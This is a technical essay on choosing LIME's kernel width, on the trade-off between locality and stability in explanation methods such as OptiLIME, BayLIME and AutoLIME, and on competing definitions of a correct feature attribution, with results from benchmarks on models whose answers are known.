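The user has to decide how much error is acceptable, and the smallest stable width depends on that choice and on the sample count. For the jagged version of the cubic curve, with 5,000 samples, the standard error of the slope at a small width s is about 0.012 / s^1.5. If the user accepts an error of 0.1, the smallest stable width is 0.24. Accepting 0.2 lowers it to 0.15, and keeping the limit at 0.1 but drawing ten times as many samples lowers it to 0.11. Extra samples help less when there are more features. With d features and N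 samples, the smallest stable width is proportional to N^(−1/(d+2)), so with ten features, ten times as many samples reduce it by only about 17%.

Kopper tried to find such widths on real data, using a random forest that predicts how many bicycles people in Washington, D.C. rent each day. For a selection of days, Kopper ran LIME repeatedly at widths from almost 0 to 20, allowed three features per explanation, and plotted how often LIME selected each feature. Kopper counted an explanation as stable where these frequencies were close to 0 or 1 and did not jump after a slight change in width. As the width increased, an ideal plot would show erratic selection, then a stable local set of features, then a stable global set.

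Two of the days came close to this. For one, LIME consistently selected temperature, wind speed and the weather situation at widths between 0.5 and 1, and for the other it consistently selected temperature, wind speed and season. Two more days showed a less convincing local range. For many others, Kopper struggled to find one. The selection was erratic at small widths and then changed directly to the global set, so the smallest stable width gives a global explanation on those days.

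Even in the two clear cases, the local explanation shared two of its three features with the global explanation for the same day. At large widths, LIME always selected temperature and humidity, plus wind speed for the first day and season for the second. Kopper could not determine why the days behaved so differently, because nobody knows the true local effects in this model. The plots also omit the signs of the coefficients. For the cubic model, such a plot would show perfect stability because LIME would select x at every width, even though its slope changed from negative to positive.

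*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) handles the trade-off by letting the user set a required R² and then looking for the largest kernel width that still reaches it, because larger widths generally give more stable coefficients. Visani and colleagues also argue against the ridge penalty, because such penalties help with noisy data and a black-box model's outputs contain no random noise.

For a required fit T, OptiLIME maximises

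T − |R² − T|

which is highest where R² equals T. Each LIME run gives a slightly different R², so OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimisation, a search that chooses each new width to try in light of the earlier results. In a toy example with one feature and a required R² of 0.9, it tried 20 random widths and then 40 guided ones, and settled near 0.3. The kernel printed in the paper is exp(−D²/width), with no square on the width, so 0.3 there would be about 0.39 in the library's form.

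The method assumes that R² falls and stability rises as the width grows. Visani and colleagues checked this on all 20 points of the toy dataset, and a smooth falling curve for R² and a smooth rising curve for stability fit the results closely. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it relies on Taylor's theorem, which limits the absolute error of a straight line near a point but not the share of variation the line misses. At x = 1 on the cubic curve, both the absolute error and R² shrink as the width shrinks, and no width reaches an R² of 0.9.

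At x = 0, OptiLIME's rule gives these results with unlimited samples and no penalty:

| Required R² | Kernel width | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.33 | −2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | −2.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | −1.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 or 2.33 | −1.35 or +13.35 |

Two widths give an R² of exactly 0.5, and their slopes have opposite signs. Every width above 2.33 gives an R² above 0.5, so OptiLIME has no largest width to find. Requiring an R² of 0.6 or more avoids this problem here, because it gives a single width and a negative slope, although the size of the slope still depends on the requirement. A user with a real model, however, does not know how strict the requirement has to be.

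Visani and colleagues also applied OptiLIME to a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years, trained on health data from 14,407 people. They required an R² of 0.9, which they call reasonable but do not derive. According to the explanations, one more year of age raises the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. OptiLIME chose a narrower kernel for the younger person, and the stability scores for that explanation were low. Some of the gap between the two age effects may come from the difference in kernel width. Also explaining both predictions at the same width would show how much. Each search for a width took about two minutes on a laptop.

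For unstable cases, Visani and colleagues suggest rerunning OptiLIME with a lower required R². They acknowledge that this makes the explanation more global, so the user still decides how much locality to give up.

### Changing the samples or adding prior knowledge

Part of the conflict between locality and stability comes from LIME's sampling. S-LIME, the variant by Gaudel and colleagues, removes that part by drawing equally weighted samples at the chosen distance, so changing the width no longer changes the effective sample size. The user must still choose the width, and can't do so by looking for the best fit, because for a smooth model with a nonzero slope, R² again approaches 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks. S-LIME is also hard to apply to text, because there is no obvious way to partly remove a word.

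BayLIME, Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian version of LIME, keeps the sampling and adds prior guesses for the coefficients. They tried three sources for the guesses: earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs, another explanation method's output, and a tool that searches models for backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker). A guess's influence depends on λ/α, the ratio of the confidence in the guess to the precision of the data. With 1,000 samples each weighted 0.5, a ratio of 20 gives the guess 4% of the total weight, and a ratio of 200 gives it 29%.

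On a house-price dataset, Zhao and colleagues explained the same prediction 200 times and compared how each run ranked the features. Ordinary LIME's rankings agreed poorly below about 200 samples. Prior guesses improved the agreement, more at a ratio of 200 than at 20. A fixed guess would improve agreement even if it were wrong, so they also tested whether BayLIME identified the parts of an image that affect the model's output.

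In one of these tests, they removed image patches in order of importance and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. In another, they added patches and recorded how quickly it rose. The prior guesses came from Grad-CAM, a method that makes heat maps from a network's gradients. Across 1,000 images for each sample count, BayLIME scored better than both LIME and Grad-CAM at about 100 to 400 samples, and its lead over LIME shrank as the sample count grew. The backdoor tests measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the planted trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. BayLIME raised LIME's average overlap from 0.385 to 0.406 for one type of attack and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. The gains were small, but the prior guesses were poor, with average overlaps of 0.000 and 0.150.

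BayLIME is less sensitive to the kernel width, but the prior guesses behind that result came from LIME explanations of similar inputs, so they still depend on the kernel width chosen for those explanations. Zhao and colleagues also concede that they have no rigorous way to decide which inputs are similar. They rule out choosing a guess because it leads to an attractive explanation, which they call "cheating". The same objection applies to choosing a kernel width for that reason.

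### Scoring the widths in other ways

Porcari and colleagues object that OptiLIME's fixed R² makes the trade-off between fit and stability too rigid. Their method, AutoLIME, does not require a fixed R². Its inner level fits the surrogate at a given width by weighted least squares, as LIME does. Its outer level calculates a loss from the surrogate's errors, counting all samples equally whatever their kernel weight, and looks for the width with the lowest loss.

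To calculate the cost, AutoLIME divides each error by the root-mean-square error at that width and applies the Huber loss to the result r. This loss is r²/2 up to a threshold δ and grows only in a straight line beyond it, as δ(|r| − δ/2). For a model with one output, the squares of the rescaled errors always add up to the sample count N. The total cost therefore simplifies to

N/2 − ½ · Σ (|r| − δ)²

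where the sum includes only the errors larger than δ.

The cost is lowest when the surrogate matches most samples closely and misses a few by a wide margin. That reasonably describes a good local fit, but the cost doesn't measure the absolute size of the errors, since doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. If δ is larger than every rescaled error, all widths have the same cost. The user has to choose both δ, which Porcari and colleagues set to 1, and how widely to spread the samples.

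Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on a small neural network that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk from its angle, speed and motor voltage. At an angle of π, where the response is almost linear, AutoLIME chose a kernel width equivalent to about 0.70 radians in the library's form. At π/2, where the response is strongly curved, it chose about 0.38 radians. (They report these as κ = 0.256 and κ = 3.377, where a larger κ means a narrower kernel.) A narrower kernel is expected where the response is more curved, but they also doubled the spread of the samples for the second test.

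However, the test provides little evidence about attributions. The disk's true equation contains the sine of the angle, which peaks symmetrically at π/2. If the network learned the equation accurately, the best-fitting line there has a slope of zero at every width, so the width changes only the line's height. At π, the angle's attribution would be 92% of the exact local slope at AutoLIME's width, compared with 96% at κ = 1 and 88% with no kernel. AutoLIME's choice is slightly less local there than κ = 1, but it raises the effective sample size from about 410 to 830 out of 1,000. Porcari and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

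A user can also choose the width that gives the highest score on a separate test of the explanations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (2022) to compare LIME fairly with their own method. They kept the words that LIME ranked highest in a text, blanked out the rest, and checked whether the classifier still made the same prediction. They call the rate of agreement faithfulness. The table gives it in per cent for three datasets, with 5,000 samples per explanation.

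| Kernel width | Film reviews | Posts labelled for hate speech | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| 20 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| 25 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| 30 | 69.0 | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| 35 | 70.0 | 80.6 | 85.5 |

The highest scores are at widths of 20, 35 and 25. With the library's kernel for text, a copy that keeps half of its words has a weight of 0.15 at a width of 15 and 0.70 at 35. Yet the scores for posts and news articles hardly change between these widths, so the best width for them is close to arbitrary.

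Scores on the film reviews span 12 points, with no clear trend at widths above the peak. All five scores are whole numbers, so Vo and colleagues may have used only 100 reviews for this comparison. If so, the choice of reviews alone could easily move a score by four or five points. At every width, more than a third of what LIME selected from the reviews was punctuation or common words such as "the".

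Blanking out nearly all of a long review is also a drastic change. A width tuned on this score suits a reader who wants to know which few words would be enough to produce the prediction, but it may not suit one who wants to know how a small edit would affect the prediction. The score ignores the size of each attribution.

Software can automate the search for a kernel width once the user has chosen a criterion, a tolerance and, for some methods, a prior guess. To choose the criterion, the user must still judge which question the explanation should answer, and readers need to know how the user made that choice.

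### What should a user report?

Someone who receives a LIME explanation needs enough detail to reproduce it and to judge how much it depends on the settings. At a minimum, that means:

- the software and its version, because the defaults differ;
- the kernel width, together with the kernel formula and the distance measure, which according to the documentation of eli5 has a huge effect on the result;
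- how LIME altered the input, including any bins or the reference value for images;
- the sample count, the number of features in the explanation and the ridge penalty;
- the random seeds;
- how the user chose the width, and which other widths they tried.

The seed belongs on the list because changing it alone can visibly change the result. Gruber plots two surrogates for the same curve, changing only the seed. The user should therefore run LIME with several seeds and report the spread of the results.

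The user should also repeat the explanation over a range of widths. A sensible range runs from the width below which the effective sample size is too small for a stable fit to the width at which all samples count almost equally. In standard LIME, the samples do not depend on the kernel width, so the user can save them with the model's outputs and refit the surrogate at any number of widths without querying the model again. Ten seeds with 5,000 samples each take 50,000 queries, however many widths the user examines.

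Knab and colleagues point out that when explanations vary, readers cannot tell where the instability comes from. Reporting the spread across random seeds separately from the change across kernel widths helps. If the change is clearly larger than the spread, the explanation depends on which neighbourhood is used.

For the cubic model, a full report might read: "At x = 0, the attribution of x is −2.25 at width 0.5, 0 at width 1 and +9 at width 2, with standard errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.14." These figures show that the sign depends on the size of the neighbourhood, since the standard errors are too small for sampling noise to explain the change.

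The report should also include how well the surrogate fits. The original LIME paper, as quoted in the reading notes *understanding lime*, suggests estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the samples and showing the user that estimate. R² alone is not enough, as the nearly flat line at x = 1 shows, so the report should pair it with the typical error in the units of the prediction.

If a feature keeps its sign and approximate rank across the range of widths, the user can report both without defending one particular width. If the sign changes, the user should state at which widths it changes and how large a change in the input the explanation is meant to describe.

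## What would a correct local explanation be?

Developers can check a prediction against a held-out label. If a spam filter passes a comment labelled as spam, the filter made an error. Developers can't check an attribution this way, because no dataset records how much the word "channel!" should count towards the filter's output.

Sometimes the right attribution is well defined but unknown. A rejected loan applicant may ask what score the bank's model would give the same application with a higher income. That score is a definite number, but the applicant cannot run the model to find it.

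In other cases the correct explanation is well defined but takes a lot of computation. The Shapley value, defined below, needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) calculates it exactly for a dataset with seven features, which takes 2⁷ = 128 combinations per prediction. With 20 features, each prediction would need more than a million combinations, so the paper estimates the values from 3,000 samples.

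The hardest problem is that there are several competing definitions of a correct attribution, and neither access to the model nor more computing power can settle which one is right.

### Five definitions

Let f be the black-box model, x the input and j the feature in question.

- **The gradient** is ∂f/∂xⱼ at x, the rate at which the output changes when feature j starts to change.
- **The average slope** is the mean of ∂f/∂xⱼ over a stated neighbourhood of x, for example x plus normally distributed noise of a given size.
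- **The removal effect** is f(x) − f(x without j). It requires a rule for what replaces the missing feature. LIME approaches this value, also called leave-one-out, at very small kernel widths.
- **The Shapley value** is an average of the changes that feature j causes when it joins different sets S of the other features. With d features it equals

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

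- **The set of features the model uses** has no sizes or signs. It can mean every feature that affects the output for some input, or the smallest set that keeps the output for this input about the same when the other features are removed.

In the Shapley formula, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The weights are those you get by adding the features one at a time in a random order and averaging the change in output when j is added. The Banzhaf value, which LIME approaches for images at very large kernel widths, averages the same changes with equal weights.

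A small model shows how far these definitions can differ:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁(4 − x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₃ − 2)

The input is (3, 1, 1), where the output is 6. Removing a feature means setting it to 0, and the output with all three features removed is 0.

| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average slope, normal noise with standard deviation 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.16 |
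| Removal effect | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Affects the output for some input | yes | yes | yes |
| In the smallest set that keeps the output at 6 | yes | yes | no |

The attribution of x₁ is negative under two definitions and positive under two others. With x₂ at 1, the output rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to a peak of 6.25 at x₁ = 2.5, then falls to 6 at x₁ = 3. Increasing x₁ slightly from 3 therefore lowers the output, but so does removing x₁ by setting it to 0.

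The removal effects add up to 9, although the output is 6. The product x₁x₂ contributes 3, and removing either feature eliminates it, so the sum counts that 3 twice. The Shapley values divide it equally between the two features and add up to 6. The third feature affects the output only when it exceeds 2, so its gradient, removal effect and Shapley value are all zero here, although the model uses it.

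The results also depend on the replacement value. If removing x₁ means setting it to 2 instead of 0, its removal effect is 0 and its Shapley value is −0.5.

If LIME switches features off by setting them to 0 and samples as it does for images, the formula for on/off features gives x₁ a coefficient of 3 + 3q, where q is the weighted probability that another feature stays on. When the width is small, the coefficient is close to 6, the removal effect. As the width grows, it falls toward 4.5, which is both the Banzhaf and the Shapley value for this model.

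### Truth about the model and truth about the world

All five definitions describe the model, but many readers of an explanation want to know about the disease, the customer or the loan market that the model makes predictions about. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, calls this problem "ambiguous fidelity": everyone wants faithful explanations, but people disagree about whether they should be faithful to the model or to the system behind the data.

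Watson recalls a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It assigned a low risk to patients with asthma because doctors had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. An explanation that gives asthma a negative attribution is correct about this model, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly, and dangerous for a hospital to act on that conclusion.

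The same ambiguity affects the Shapley value through v(S), the output when only some features are known. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes two versions, interventional and observational. The interventional version draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, while the observational version draws values that fit the known features.

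Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and both equal 4 in the explained case. The interventional Shapley values are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which matches the model's formula. The observational values are 2 and 2, because knowing either feature reveals the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

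Watson similarly concludes that methods that vary features independently, as LIME does, suit audits, such as checking whether a model relies on race, but that someone using the model to learn about a disease needs a method that respects how the features depend on each other. Even then, correlation alone does not establish a cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attributions describe associations and can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

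Published research often confuses what is true of the model with what is true of the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used LIME or SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It found that 42% treated explanations of a model as facts about the data, and another 15% used ambiguous wording.

To show the danger, they simulated 5,000 loan applications using an approval rule they had written, then trained a neural network to predict the decisions. For one applicant with no late payments, SHAP gave the number of late payments the largest positive attribution. Under the approval rule, late payments reduce the chance of a loan.

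The two statements are compatible. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is

φⱼ = βⱼ · (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

where βⱼ is the slope. The slope for late payments is negative, and this applicant's 0 is well below the average of 12, so the product is positive. The attribution means that having no late payments helped this applicant. A researcher who reads the sign as the direction of the effect would conclude that late payments help people get loans.

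Ragodos and colleagues count such reversals as failures of SHAP to match the data. When they divided each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its mean, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. Much of the mismatch therefore came from comparing two different quantities. In the simulation, late payments affect approval both directly and by lowering the credit score, and Ragodos and colleagues chose to include both routes in the "true effect".

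LIME did poorly on this test too. Across 100 more simulated datasets with linear rules, it got the sign of an effect right only about half the time when there were more than 20 features, even though every trained model was at least 82% accurate. This comparison can't show which errors came from LIME and which came from the models' own departures from the rules.

Researchers who evaluate explanation methods usually judge explanations against the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) do so explicitly in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, using the removal effect as the right answer. By this standard, a correct explanation must report a misleading pattern if the model relies on it, as LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier did.

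### Explanation methods as answers to different questions

Methods that all aim to explain the model can still measure different things. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show that eight popular methods all fit a linear surrogate to the black-box model around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the surrogate has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

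| Method | Altered inputs | Surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus normal noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME without on/off features | input plus normal noise | outputs |
| Gradient × input | input scaled down very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
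| LIME | features switched off, weighted by LIME's kernel | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off, weighted to give Shapley values | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | outputs |

They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If d is the smallest maximum error that any linear surrogate can achieve over all possible inputs, then every linear surrogate, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. This follows because, by the definition of d, every surrogate has an error at least that large at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that contains that input.

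For example, the line −3x closely fits the earlier cubic model f(x) = x³ − 3x around x = 0, but at x = 3 the line gives −9 and the model gives 18.

Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. Once the user specifies the neighbourhood, the type of surrogate and the measure of error, those choices determine the best surrogate. The theorem rules nothing out when the black-box model is itself linear in the surrogate's features, because d is then zero and one surrogate can fit everywhere.

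They illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the test that altered inputs in roughly the way its own methods do. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a more recent benchmark on tabular data, also found no method that was best under all conditions.

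To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement called model recovery. If the black-box model is linear, the explanation should reproduce its coefficients. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the gradient is 2, which meets the requirement. Methods that set the feature to zero return 2 × 3 = 6, which does not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods based on added noise for continuous data.

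Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, would choose the 6. They define the correct explanation as each feature's contribution to the output. They reject the gradient as a standard because a feature with a negative slope can still make a positive contribution, as x₁ does in the table of definitions. The two papers therefore disagree even about a straight line with a known formula, since the 2 describes the effect of changing x slightly and the 6 describes how the output came to be 6.

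### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They worried most about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that attribution sizes could not be compared across methods.

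Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network that classifies news articles, they measured the share of the top 11 positions in which two methods put the same word. For most pairs of methods, this share was below 0.1. It would be about 0.02 for two random rankings of a text of typical length, about 44 words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, was 0.001.

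Sampling noise probably explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues either raised the sample counts until the explanations stopped changing noticeably or used far more samples than recommended. They suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find "the true explanation", so the methods err in different ways.

The pattern of agreement points more towards different definitions. On COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues' account predicts these groups, because methods in the first add noise to the input and methods in the second scale it. If the methods were failing in unrelated ways, there would be no reason for this grouping.

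In practice, people often settle such disagreements by habit. In a separate survey, 14 respondents said they met disagreements in their work. Seven followed a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. When respondents chose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one fitted their intuition better. Choosing an explanation for that reason is circular, just like choosing a kernel width because the result makes sense.

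*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. If this training makes the models simpler, the definitions may give similar answers, and the choice between them would matter less. This approach doesn't help explain a model that is already trained.

### Does a correct answer exist?

Many papers say that local explanations have no ground truth, meaning no independently known correct attribution to score them against. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) presents this as a paradox. If researchers could extract the true importance of each feature from a black-box model, they would have no reason to call it a black box or to explain it. The paper concludes that comparing explanations directly with the truth is "challenging, if not impossible".

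The paradox depends on what "black box" means. In LIME's setting, it means the user can see only inputs and outputs, which is enough to answer many precise questions without knowing how the model works inside. Two queries give the exact effect of removing a feature. If the model is smooth, two queries at nearby inputs give a close estimate of the gradient. For a text with ten distinct words, 1,024 queries give the exact Shapley values and the exact coefficients LIME would reach with unlimited samples at any kernel width.

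Watson lists the conditions under which such questions are easy to answer: the model does not change between queries, gives the same output every time and costs little to run. Researchers can run both versions of an input through a fixed model and compare the results, whereas they can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If the provider updates the model or limits access, researchers may be unable to find the answer, but it is still a fact about the model at the time of the prediction.

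So a ground truth exists for any question that is fully stated, including the neighbourhood and what replaces a removed feature, but nothing in the model determines which question to ask. In the three-feature example, −1, 6 and 4.5 are all true of x₁, and knowing the full formula does not make any one of them the importance of x₁.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares attributions to the mean and the median. Both are exact facts about a set of incomes, but they measure different things, so it would make no sense to run a benchmark to find out which is correct.

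They also describe two ways to justify a formal definition of an informal idea. One is convergence, as when several mathematicians independently defined what it means for a function to be computable and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. Definitions of feature importance, however, give different answers.

The other way is to list the properties that any acceptable definition must have and prove that only one definition has them. The Shapley value, for example, is the only attribution that adds up to the total change in output, treats interchangeable features equally, gives zero to features that never change the output, and adds across models when their outputs are added. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and in the example a different replacement value changed the Shapley value of x₁ from 4.5 to −0.5. A reader who wants to know the effect of a small change also has no reason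 to require the attributions to add up to a particular total.

The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because it demands an accurate claim about the model without specifying what that claim should be. Once someone specifies the claim, the explanation is either right or wrong.

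Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The notice has to state the principal reasons, and the official guidance says these must describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore describe the model rather than the world. But the guidance doesn't specify which group the applicant should be compared with. In its two examples of acceptable methods, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The same person could receive different reasons under the two methods, and both notices would be accurate.

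For LIME, the specification must include the kernel width. An attribution that is correct for its width can still be unsuitable for the user's purpose. For example, the cubic model's +9 at width 2 is unsuitable if the user wants to know about small changes in x.

Even an explanation that correctly answers a precise question may reveal very little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative without assumptions about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a gradient of −1 at one point is compatible with almost any behaviour a short distance away. The user needs a reason beyond the attribution itself to believe that the model is smooth or simple nearby.

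## What do tests on models with known answers show?

Once researchers define a correct attribution, they can test LIME on a model whose correct attributions they already know. Kopper used simulated data with known slopes. Other researchers have used models simple enough to read, networks whose weights they set by hand, and datasets containing a planted clue that a model needs to predict accurately. Some of these tests only check whether LIME finds the right features, while others also compare the signs and sizes of the attributions.

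### Finding the features a model uses

In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two readable classifiers, sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They limited each classifier to ten words per review and knew which words it had used. They then ran LIME on the 400 test reviews in each set, with 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the library's default, and the other settings chosen by cross-validation. LIME selected ten words for each review. On average, these included more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

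That is good evidence that LIME can pick out a few relevant words among many. In a review with 100 different words, ten words chosen at random would include a tenth of the relevant ones on average. A comparison method that deletes one word at a time did poorly on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once.

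The score, called recall, ignores the sign and size of the attributions. LIME would get perfect recall for the review "not good" at both kernel widths tried earlier, although the coefficient of "good" is negative at one and positive at the other.

Logistic regression also makes the choice of width easy, because each word always raises or always lowers the predicted probability, whatever other words are present. If LIME keeps or deletes each word independently, each word's coefficient is a positively weighted average of that word's effects, so its sign is the same at every width. A decision tree can contain reversals like the one between "not" and "good", but recall does not measure them.

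A second experiment in the same paper also depends on the signs and sizes of the weights. In each of 100 runs, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether deleting them changed the classifier's prediction. They then deleted the same words from LIME's surrogate and checked whether its prediction changed too. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct identifications with the share of cases found. Across four types of classifier and both sets of reviews, LIME scored between 92% and 97%. A method based on gradients scored between 82% and 94%, and the method that deletes single words scored between 45% and 58%.

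A surrogate can accurately predict the effect of deleting a random quarter of a review's words only if its coefficients add up to roughly the right total. However, these deletions produce texts much like the samples LIME used to fit the surrogate, so the experiment gives less information about how well the surrogate predicts the effect of small edits.

### Scoring signs and sizes

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared the attributions themselves with exact answers. Their models were sums of terms, each involving one feature or a small group of features. A term's correct contribution is its value for the explained input. For example, in the model x₁ + x₂², the contributions at (1, 3) are 1 and 9.

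The researchers calculated LIME's contributions by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. They used 5,000 samples, switched off binning, and did not tune any settings. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 if the two sets are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up smooth curves, and the neural networks in the table also add up separate terms.

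| Dataset | Model | LIME's error | SHAP's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit applications | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit applications | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

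LIME's errors on the GAMs look disastrous, but they come partly from the definition of a contribution. Suppose a feature's training values follow a standard normal distribution and the explained input has x = 1. If the model's term is x², its contribution is 1, and if it is x³, its contribution is also 1. With unlimited samples, no penalty and the library's kernel, LIME gives these values:

| Kernel width | LIME's contribution for x² | LIME's contribution for x³ |
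|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.52 |
| 0.75 (the default for one feature) | 1.28 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.52 |
| very large | 0.00 | 3.00 |

A width of 1 happens to give the right answer for x², but no width does for x³. Even the exact local slope gives the wrong answer here, because the slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, while the term contributes only 1.

SHAP's tiny errors also follow largely from the definition. In a model without interactions, a feature's Shapley value is the value of its term minus that term's average. Carmichael and Scheirer take the average from the known model and add it back before scoring, so SHAP has to match the answer apart from estimation error. They make no comparable correction for LIME and don't divide its intercept among the features. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SHAP describes models better in general,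 but it is a good reason not to treat a LIME coefficient multiplied by the feature's value as that feature's contribution.

The scoring is lenient when a term involves several features. If a term in x₁ and x₂ contributes 6 to the model's output, Carmichael and Scheirer compare 6 with the sum of LIME's contributions for the two features. Contributions of +8 and −2 would count as perfect, so the score can miss a wrong sign within an interaction.

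They also generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. All the methods' errors tended to grow with the number of features and interactions. LIME explained only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It usually failed because it sampled values for which a formula is undefined, such as a negative number inside a logarithm. The training values lay between −1 and 1, but LIME draws unbinned features from a normal distribution, which puts about 8% of its draws outside that range. Among formulas with many features, LIME could explain only the simpler ones, so its average error misleadingly seems to fall as features are added.

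In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) built synthetic classifiers from explicit rules instead of training them. Carmichael and Scheirer group this test with those that use a stand-in for the exact contribution, such as the gradient. If the gradient were the right answer for x² at x = 1, LIME should return 2, and the best width would be close to zero. Under the additive benchmark, the best width for the same model and input would be 1. So even when the model's formula is known, the best width depends on what LIME is supposed to report.

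### When a low score may be the model's fault

In many tests, the designer plants a feature in the data, trains a model, and assumes that the model has learned to use the feature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *AttributionLab* where that assumption is wrong. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it classified all the edge objects correctly but only half of the central ones, which is no better than guessing. A correct explanation would give the central object no weight, and would fail a test that assumed both objects mattered.

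When an explanation scores badly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the "blame problem" and argues that it affects tests on planted data, tests that delete or alter features, tests that randomise the model, and comparisons with human reasoning. Akhavan Rahnama proposes taking the correct answer from a model that people can interpret directly, as the 2016 test does, but adds that this approach has its own limitations and that evaluating local explanations remains an open problem.

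One of Akhavan Rahnama's examples takes the idea too far. LIME highlights the body of a bird in a photograph, which Akhavan Rahnama treats as correct. When an evaluator blanks out the body, the network still predicts a bird, so LIME gets a poor score. Akhavan Rahnama attributes the score to the network making a wrong prediction on a distorted image. But if a feature's correct importance is defined as the effect of removing it, the network's prediction on the distorted image determines that importance, even if the prediction is wrong. By that definition, the body had little importance and LIME overstated it.

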